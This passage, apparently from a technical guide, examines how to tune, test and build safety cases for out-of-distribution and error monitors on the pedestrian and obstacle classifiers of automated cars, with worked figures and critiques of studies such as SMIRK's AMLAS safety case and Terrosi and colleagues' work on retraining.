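Automatic tuning also needs a suitable measure to maximize. Dang and colleagues first used the F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are right. In 116 of 864 experiments, tuning for F1 produced a threshold that rejected every image. The g-mean, which is the square root of the product of the share of errors caught and the share of correct predictions accepted, worked better.

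The g-mean would still be a poor choice for a car. A monitor that catches 95% of errors and accepts 99% of correct frames has a g-mean of 0.970, while one that catches 90% and accepts 99.99% has a g-mean of 0.949. Tuning for the g-mean would therefore select the first monitor, which raises 100 times as many false alarms.

### Waiting for several alarms in a row

The car can ignore isolated alarms and respond only after several in a row. If frames were independent and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million.

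But false alarms, like the classifier's misses, tend to persist from frame to frame. Suppose the monitor still raises a false alarm on 1% of frames overall, but after a false alarm on one frame, the chance of another on the next is 90%. False alarms then come in runs that average ten frames. The table shows how many runs are long enough for the car to respond.

| Alarms required in a row | Added delay | Distance travelled | Responses in 1,000 hours, independent frames | Responses in 1,000 hours, correlated frames |
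|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 356,000 | 36,000 |
| 2 | 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 3,560 | 32,400 |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 2.8 m | 36 | 29,200 |
| 4 | 0.3 s | 4.2 m | 0.4 | 26,200 |
| 12 | 1.1 s | 15.3 m | Practically none | 11,300 |

If frames were independent, the car could meet the limit on emergency stops by waiting for four alarms in a row. Because frames are correlated, it would have to wait for about 100, but only 12 fit before the braking deadline. Waiting for three or four alarms still helps with brief disturbances, such as a flash of reflected light. The car needs different evidence, such as lidar data, to remove the long runs of alarms.

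Missed alarms can also persist from frame to frame. A monitor that catches 95% of the frames the classifier misclassifies might catch every such frame for 19 out of 20 obstacles and miss every one for the twentieth, in which case checking more frames won't help it detect the error on that obstacle.

### A test procedure

Testers can start with known triggering conditions, such as fog, rain, darkness, low sun, a dirty lens and lost cargo. They can imitate some by degrading ordinary images, as Vardal and colleagues did with haze and blur. Two kinds of degradation at five strengths each give 25 combinations. Testing the classifier on all of them shows where it begins to fail and whether two mild problems are serious together.

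The simulated conditions have to resemble real ones in the ways that affect the monitor. The haze in that study blends every pixel with a fixed colour to the same degree, whereas real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones. If fog makes an object 40 m away lose half its contrast, an object 10 m away loses only about 16%. A test with uniform haze could therefore make the monitor's task too easy, because the road just ahead of the car would look as hazy as a distant lorry.

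Testers should test the monitor on kinds of shift that were not used to develop it. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* proposes tuning a detector on one set of unfamiliar images and testing it on others. For the example car, engineers could tune with fog and darkness and test with low sun and lost cargo, then swap the groups. They should also keep all frames from one place in the same set, whether for tuning or testing. Dario and colleagues did this with runways, because images of the same runway are so similar that a random split would have leaked training data into the validation set.

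Held-out shifts still cover only conditions that somebody thought of. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) argues that developers can measure a detector's false-alarm rate but not its absolute detection rate for unknown inputs, because nobody has a representative sample of them. It makes an exception for specific causes of out-of-scope use. For example, if developers estimate that half of all out-of-scope uses happen because a vehicle has left Germany, and a position check detects 99% of those, they can estimate that the check alone detects 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses.

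The results should give a separate figure for each condition, as required for the example car. If a monitor catches 99.9% of misses in five conditions and 60% in low sun, the average is 93%, which doesn't match the rate in any of the six. *In or Out?* also advises researchers to publish results for each kind of unfamiliar input, so readers can find the ones relevant to their own use.

Testers should score the monitor on each encounter with an obstacle rather than each frame. An object visible from 40 m stays in view for about 29 frames before the example car would hit it, and the car must start braking within the first 12 to stop in time. A monitor that raises an alarm on frames 13 to 29 is right in 59% of frames but always too late, while one that raises a single alarm on frame 5 is right in only 3% of frames but lets the car stop in time if it responds.

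Testers should also weight each error by its danger. Ferreira and colleagues contrast missing a pedestrian with mistaking a tree for a street lamp, which might not change what the car does. One possible weight is the energy of the resulting collision. Suppose one monitor misses five obstacles that the car hits at 50 km/h, and another misses ten that it hits at 10 km/h. A collision at 50 km/h has 25 times the energy of one at 10 km/h, so the weighted totals are 125 for the first monitor and 10 for the second. Testers should publish the unweighted counts too, because any weighting involves a judgement about how much each person's injuries count.

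Testing the monitor in a closed-loop simulation is worthwhile only after that. In such a simulation, an alarm changes the car's speed and therefore the frames that follow. Testers run each scenario with and without the monitor and count the collisions it prevents and the unnecessary interventions it causes. Work cited by Ferreira and colleagues found that simulations exposed safety violations that tests on stored data had not. For example, an alarm that looks timely on a recording may make the simulated car brake in front of a lorry.

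Testers can then run the monitor on recorded drives, because simulators imitate real images imperfectly. The recorded car can't respond to an alarm, but testers can measure when each alarm came and how often the monitor would have interrupted a safe journey. They should run the monitor on the car's own computer and count late results as missing.

### How many errors a test needs

Suppose the monitor catches all n independent errors in a test. If its true missed-alarm rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on p of about 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 99% of dangerous misses, testers therefore need about 300 of them without a missed alarm. If the monitor fails to flag one, they need about 475 in total, and if it fails to flag two, about 630.

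The example car's requirement covers six conditions, so testers need at least 1,800 dangerous misses, 300 for each condition. Under the earlier assumptions, the car persistently misses a pedestrian once in 100,000 hours. Collecting 300 such misses would take 30 million hours, so testers have to provoke them with simulated weather, staged objects on a test track or a search for images that the classifier gets wrong. Provoked errors may be easier or harder to detect than those on the road. Because frames of the same misplaced box largely repeat one error, 300 of them provide much less evidence than 300 separate errors.

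To have a good chance of passing, a monitor also has to exceed the requirement. If it catches exactly 99% of errors, it has only a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row. If it catches 99.9%, the chance is 74%.

The same rule applies to false alarms. To support a limit of one needless emergency stop in 1,000 hours, the monitor has to run for about 3,000 hours of ordinary driving without causing one. A small test fleet can do this, but it has to repeat the test after any change that could affect the alarms.

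### An emergency brake and its monitor on one computer

A monitor can also make the classifier worse by taking its computing time. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) studied this in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, using an object detector and an OOD detector that shared a small graphics processor. Either detector could trigger emergency braking, but the system discarded any result that missed its 250 ms deadline.

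The researchers defined risk as the probability of each kind of failure multiplied by its severity. They gave failing to brake for a hazard a severity of 3, because it can lead to a head-on collision, and needless braking a severity of 1:

risk = 3 × P(no braking despite a hazard) + 1 × P(braking without a hazard)

Suppose the object detector alone fails to brake for a hazard in 10% of all images and brakes needlessly in 2%. If a missed hazard is weighted three times as heavily as needless braking, the risk is 0.32. Adding an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector that catches half of the missed hazards but causes needless braking in another 8% of images reduces the risk to 0.25. If the OOD detector causes needless braking in another 20% of images instead of 8%, the risk is 0.37, which is higher than with the object detector alone.

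The main design choice was the size of the images. Larger images help the object detector find small objects, but they take longer to process, so the detector misses more deadlines. The OOD detector ran first on every frame and used part of the 250 ms that the two detectors shared. The researchers compared an autoencoder that rebuilds the whole image with a version that computes only the compressed list of numbers and monitors the number that responds most to rain. The
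 smaller version did better in every experiment because the full autoencoder missed too many deadlines.

Training both networks for every combination of sizes would have taken too long, so the researchers used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the risks measured so far and uses it to choose the next combination to try. The test images came from the CARLA simulator, with artificial rain at ten levels from 0% to 90%. Images with more than 10% rain counted as out of distribution because the object detector's performance began to fall at that point.

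| | Object detector alone, 4 frames/s | With OOD detector, 4 frames/s | With OOD detector, 3 frames/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk found | 0.634 | 0.210 | 0.274 |
| Object detector's image size | 192 × 192 | 160 × 160 | 384 × 384 |
| OOD detector's image size | None | 64 × 64 | 16 × 16 |
| Share of time the processor was busy | 93% | 92% | 66% |

At 4 frames a second, the best design ran the object detector on smaller images than it used alone, which left more time for the OOD detector. At 5 frames a second, no design met the limits. Slowing to 3 frames a second allowed more processing time but didn't reduce the risk further, which the researchers attribute to the accuracy of the two networks.

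Yuhas and Easwaran report a risk reduction of 42.3%. In their table, risk falls from 0.6337 to 0.2104, so the published percentage appears to be the absolute difference (0.4233). As a share of the original risk, the reduction is 67%.

The result is less impressive as a design for a real car. Needless braking accounted for most of the remaining risk, so it must have occurred in more than 10% of the test images. At 4 frames a second and with the same mix of images, the car would brake needlessly on over 1,500 images an hour. The researchers also counted any visible vehicle or pedestrian as a hazard, however far away. A car that braked on every image would therefore have a risk equal to the share of images without a vehicle or pedestrian. If four images in five contained one, its risk would be 0.2, slightly below that of the optimised system.

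The researchers acknowledge that they treated successive frames as independent and that the calculated risk holds only if the test data contain the same rare cases as the road. Their study is an early demonstration that engineers should choose the classifier, the monitor and the computing budget together, but it doesn't show that the resulting brake would be safe to use.

Lin and colleagues later predicted collisions instead of relying on unfamiliarity. In 2026, Dario and colleagues tested several monitors together on 2,212 simulated runway images without added defects. The runway detector was wrong on 20% of the images, by a strict standard that also counted badly placed boxes as errors.

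| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Correct detections rejected, as a share of all images | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft position and angle | 23% | 16% | 22% |
| Image properties | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Activation ranges | 20% | 7% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 31% | 24% |

Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of all images. They caught only slightly more errors than the roughly 41% that rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught. The activation monitor was clearly better than chance, but it missed four errors in five. Dario and colleagues conclude that systems with such monitors are still unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

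## Arguing that the monitored classifier is safe enough

Suppose a monitor catches all 300 dangerous misses in a fog test. Before a company lets the example car drive itself, it also has to show that the test fog resembled real fog, that the brakes respond in time, and that the car runs the software the testers used. A safety case connects this evidence to a claim about the car, so an outside assessor can look for gaps.

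### Claim, setting, sub-claims and evidence

The claim for the example car might be that obstacles missed by its classifier cause at most one fatal collision with a pedestrian in 10 million hours. The claim applies only to town roads, speeds up to 50 km/h, the weather in the ODD, and particular versions of the classifier and the monitor. The engineers divide the claim into sub-claims that they can support with evidence.

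| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Catching 99 of every 100 dangerous misses is enough | The calculation from the accepted collision rate, with data on how often pedestrians enter the car's path |
| The monitor catches that many in time | Test results for each of the six conditions in the requirement |
| The car stops after an alarm | Track measurements of the delay between the alarm and full braking |
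| All of this stays true after release | Labelled samples from the fleet and a record of every software change |

The claim fails if any of the four sub-claims is false. If the engineers are 95% confident in each and their doubts are unrelated, they can be only 81% confident in all four. Hodge and colleagues add that someone must approve the safety case before release and maintain it for as long as the system operates.

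Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a 2021 method from the University of York, provides a template for arguing that a machine-learned component is safe enough. The best public example of its use is the safety case for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator.

### How SMIRK decides to brake

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published SMIRK's code, data and safety case together. SMIRK assists a human driver by braking for pedestrians:

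1. The radar detects an object, and the software calculates the time to collision. If it is less than 4 s, the next check begins.
2. A small YOLOv5 network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If it finds one, the anomaly detector, an autoencoder, checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. A rule check rejects physically impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
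5. If the detection passes every check, the car brakes at full force.

An alarm from the anomaly detector therefore cancels braking, whereas the example car's braking alarm starts it. The anomaly detector also runs only after YOLOv5 finds a pedestrian, so it can't catch pedestrians that YOLOv5 misses.

The design follows from the hazard analysis by Borg and colleagues, who considered a missed pedestrian highly controllable, because the driver can still brake, and needless braking almost uncontrollable. An assessor could dispute both ratings, because a distracted driver may not brake for a missed pedestrian, and the drivers who complained of phantom braking typically overrode it. In a car without a driver, nobody would brake if the anomaly detector rejected a real pedestrian.

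SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on single-lane country roads, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic, no dirt on the sensors and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

### The six stages of AMLAS

| Stage | Question | SMIRK's main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which safety requirements depend on the learned component? | Hazard analysis, system description and ODD |
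| 2. Requirements | Do the component's own requirements cover them? | Numerical limits and a formal inspection by the project partners |
| 3. Data | Are the data relevant, complete, balanced and accurate? | 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians, 100 with geometric shapes, and automated checks |
| 4. Learning | Did the developers train the network properly? | A development log and the developers' own tests |
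| 5. Verification | Does the network pass tests on data its developers didn't use? | Tests by engineers who took no part in developing it |
| 6. Deployment | Does it still work inside the complete system? | 38 simulated driving scenarios and a log of known errors |

Together the stages involve 34 items of evidence. Twelve are templates for the arguments and the completed arguments. Others are descriptions, requirements, data sets and logs, and only a few are test results, so the number of items is a poor measure of their strength. Borg and colleagues observe that even this very restricted system needed a large safety case.

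### How the team set the anomaly detector's threshold

The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a geometric shape on the road barely changed the reconstruction error. The team then gave it only the part of the image inside YOLOv5's detection box, stretched to a standard shape. This made the anomaly detector better at rejecting objects but removed a possible check for bad weather.

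The autoencoder compresses its input by about 97%, and a detection counts as an anomaly if its reconstruction error exceeds 0.004. The team chose this threshold using validation images, part of the development data, so that it rejected roughly as many samples as there were known outliers. The only outliers in the development data were cylinders, which appeared in 0.23% of the images. If the proportion was the same among the 27,843 validation images, the threshold depended on about 64 cylinder images. Adding more of them would have lowered the threshold, even if the pedestrian images had stayed the same.

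The anomaly detector couldn't reliably distinguish cylinders from pedestrians at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 m away. Once the detector rejects an object, that object stays rejected in all later frames, so a single false alarm can prevent braking for the rest of an encounter.

### What the anomaly detector contributes

For the independent tests, the engineers used a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker, none of whom appeared in the development data. They also used cubes and pyramids. The table gives the results for four requirements, as percentages of images or of five-image sequences. About 3% of the images showed no pedestrian.

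| Requirement | Limit | YOLOv5 alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm and process 10 images a second. Its largest position error was 12.8 cm, and it took at most 52 ms to process an image in the driving tests.

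The anomaly detector removed 307 of YOLOv5's 330 false detections within 80 m, including every geometric shape. It also rejected 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians, which raised misses from 210 to 2,972. These totals can't be used to predict the balance between false detections removed and pedestrians missed on a real road, where pedestrians would make up a much smaller share of the objects that radar detects.

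SMIRK does not pass all the tests by the written limits, with or without its anomaly detector. With the anomaly detector, it fails the last requirement in the table, which allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences. Borg and colleagues compared the result with a limit of 3% and reported a pass. Without the anomaly detector, SMIRK meets that requirement but produces too many false detections.

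The average also doesn't show which pedestrians are affected. Of the 2,762 rejected detections, 2,546 were of the road worker, the only man in these tests. All the rejections happened within 50 m. About a third of the images at that distance showed him, so the anomaly detector rejected him in more than 8% of his images. The limit for misses is 7%, so SMIRK would fail if the limit applied to each kind of pedestrian separately. SMIRK is also required to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance.

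Borg and colleagues considered children the most difficult group and showed that SMIRK met three of the limits for them. But most of the errors with children occurred at distances over 80 m, outside the range of the requirements. The road worker's results suggest that the anomaly detector treated an unfamiliar person as an error, perhaps because of his work clothes. Road workers are explicitly among the people SMIRK has to protect.

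The team then tested the complete system. SMIRK started braking at the first possible frame in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 m or 20 m from the car. The car also braked in at least four scenarios with the road worker, so the rejections of individual images didn't prevent braking in those scenarios. The car never braked needlessly in the 13 scenarios with a geometric shape, and SMIRK also passed repeat tests with small random changes.

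These tests show that the parts work together, but 25 successes are too few to establish a low failure rate. By the rule of 3/n, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%. Even if the 25 repeats counted as independent tests, it could be as high as 6%.

### Training and testing in one simulator

SMIRK's training images, test images and driving scenarios all come from the same simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC. If the simulator renders skin, clothing or asphalt unrealistically, YOLOv5 can learn those features and still do well in every test. Detecting the new pedestrians would show that the network can recognise other figures from the same catalogue, but not that it can recognise real people.

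Borg and colleagues conclude that synthetic data particularly limit the validity of negative examples (images of things that are not pedestrians). The simulated scene contains only what the developers put there, and hardly anything varies except the moving clouds. On a real road, the camera would also see bins, dogs, statues, shadows and life-size advertisements showing people. The anomaly detector's perfect record with cubes and pyramids is therefore weak evidence that it would reject any of these.

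The radar tests are limited too, because Borg and colleagues gave every pedestrian the same simulated radar reflection and every geometric shape a simple spherical one. They acknowledge that more realistic reflections might have changed the driving results.

They also did not test covariate shift outside the narrow ODD, such as fog, darkness, low sun or a dirty lens. This is consistent with SMIRK's declared ODD, which excludes these conditions. But the safety case then relies on a person or another system to recognise that the car has left the ODD.

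### What a public road would require

A company that wanted to use this argument for a driverless car would need at least the following additions:

- Real recordings from the intended roads, with many kinds of harmless objects and with people who sit, lie, push bicycles or walk in groups.
- A monitor that can detect missed obstacles, for example with lidar, and a safe response that doesn't depend on a driver.
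- Tests in fog, rain, darkness and low sun, with separate results for each condition and each kind of person.
- Track tests with the actual camera, radar, computer and brakes. In earlier work, Borg and colleagues found that similar scenarios could give considerably different results in different simulators.
- An assessor from outside the project, and a company that accepts responsibility. SMIRK's industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what.

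The company would also have to derive the limits from the harm it is willing to accept. SMIRK's 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and the team checked that the system could meet it, but that doesn't establish how many people such a system would injure. In the BMW framework described earlier, Werling and colleagues estimate the risk by simulation, then use sensitivity analysis to examine how the inputs affect it. In the example car, the analysis might show that the uncertain rate of joint misses in fog matters more than the monitor's accuracy in daylight. The company would then know to collect more data in fog.

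Assumptions about the driver need the same attention. For example, the QM rating by Abbaspour and colleagues would no longer apply if a later version of the car drove itself, even with the same classifier.

### Why retraining can invalidate the monitor

Retraining can change a network's internal values without changing its labels. In a ReLU network, engineers could multiply all the activations in one layer by 1.2 and divide the next layer's weights by 1.2, and every output would stay the same. The activation-range monitor described earlier allowed values from 4.5 to 9.5 for one activation. A training image that used to give a value of 9 would now give 10.8, so the monitor would raise a false alarm.

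Retraining changes the classifier's activations in ways that are hard to predict, so engineers have to record new ranges, means and covariances each time, and set new thresholds for softmax and energy scores. A monitor that uses only the image avoids this problem, but it can still become outdated. If the engineers add thousands of foggy images to the training data, the new classifier may handle fog well while the old monitor still flags fog as unfamiliar.

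Even a lidar monitor with no learned parts can become less effective. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) trained a network to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved five versions during training. The monitor used lidar to detect obstacles and could trigger emergency braking. They first ran each version without the monitor on 2,400 test scenarios, until it crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed each run with the monitor able to brake during the last two seconds before a crash. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes it prevented.

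The table compares the second version with the fifth, which had the lowest crash rate without the monitor.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor, version 2 → 5 | Coverage, version 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with the monitor, version 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice as many pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
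| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The fifth version drove better than the second in all four kinds of traffic, but with the monitor it crashed more often than the second did. It averaged 0.174 crashes per kilometre. Assuming that the monitor's coverage stayed the same would have led to a prediction of 0.107.

Retraining a classifier can reduce its dangerous errors but increase the number that the monitor misses. Suppose an old classifier makes 100 dangerous errors and the monitor catches 80. Retraining removes 70 of those 80 but adds five new errors that the monitor can't catch. The classifier now makes only 35 dangerous errors, but the monitor misses 25 instead of 20, and its coverage has dropped from 80% to 29%. If retraining had only removed errors, coverage could still have fallen, but the car would have been no less safe. Engineers should therefore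 look for new errors as well as count the total.

Terrosi and colleagues stress that their simulated car was immature and far too dangerous for real use, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other cars. Their test also left out crashes caused by the monitor's false alarms. But the result is enough to refute a safety case that assumes a monitor's coverage stays the same after the classifier is retrained. Engineers have to measure the new classifier and the monitor together.

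### The order of work for an update

Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding before release how the company will respond to problems that the monitor reveals. A shift may require changes to the classifier, the monitor and the safety case. For the example car, the work could follow this order:

1. **Re-derive the references.** The engineers record new activation statistics, refit any learned monitor and set the thresholds on ordinary drives that they didn't use for training. They give the classifier, monitor and thresholds one version number, so that no car can combine parts from different versions.
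2. **Rerun the held-out shifts.** They repeat the tests in all six conditions, including the types of fog, glare and lost cargo that they kept out of development. They also list every obstacle that the old version handled and the new one misses. If they have used a test to correct the new version, they need fresh data for the final result.
3. **Run the new version silently.** Both versions process the same frames, but only the old one controls the car. The silent run can also supply the 3,000 hours of driving needed to check the limit on needless emergency stops. People label the frames on which the versions disagree, plus a random sample of the rest, because both versions may miss the same obstacle.
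4. **Release it in stages.** The company might start with 10 cars, then 100, then the whole fleet. It sets limits in advance for needless stops, late alarms and missed obstacles, and pauses the release if the cars exceed one.
5. **Keep a way back.** The company stores the complete old version and tests that cars can return to it while parked. If the cars have received a new camera in the meantime, the old version may no longer be safe, and they may have to stay off the road instead.

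Running the new version silently alongside the old one can't show how the new version's braking would affect traffic, because the old version controls the car. If the car's computer can't run both versions on time, the engineers have to replay recordings elsewhere and check the new version's speed separately.

A staged release mainly limits the damage from serious mistakes. Ten cars driving eight hours a day cover 2,400 hours in a month. If the classifier persistently misses a pedestrian about once in 100,000 hours, those cars will probably encounter no such miss. A month without such a miss is therefore little evidence about the monitor's catch rate, and the company still has to support that rate with the tests in step 2.

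### Questions for judging a monitor

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which errors must the monitor catch, and how soon? | A calculation from the accepted harm to a catch rate and a deadline |
| Can it detect a missed obstacle, or only a false one? | Tests with real obstacles that the classifier labelled as road |
| Does it detect errors or only unfamiliar images? | The share of classifier errors it catches and the share of correct frames that cause alarms, from the same test |
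| What does the car do after an alarm? | Tests of the whole chain, including what happens after a false alarm |
| How often will it interrupt a safe journey? | Needless slowdowns and emergency stops per 1,000 hours of ordinary driving |
| Against which shifts did the engineers test it? | Separate results for each condition, with a list of the data they used to set the threshold |
| Does it fail for particular people or objects? | Missed and false alarms for each group, such as road workers and children |
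| Do its errors last for a whole encounter? | Results for each encounter, with the time of the alarm relative to the braking deadline |
| Are there enough tests to support the catch rate? | The number of independent dangerous misses in each condition |
| What could make the classifier and the monitor fail together? | Joint miss rates in fog and low sun, and an analysis of shared sensors, training data and computers |
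| Does it work outside the simulator? | Track tests and recorded drives with the car's own sensors |
| Do the results apply to the software now in the car? | A version record and new joint tests after every retraining |
| How would the company discover that its claim is false? | Labelled samples that include frames without an alarm, and limits that lead to a specified action |
| Has anyone independent challenged the argument? | An outside assessor's report, including the objections that the company hasn't resolved |
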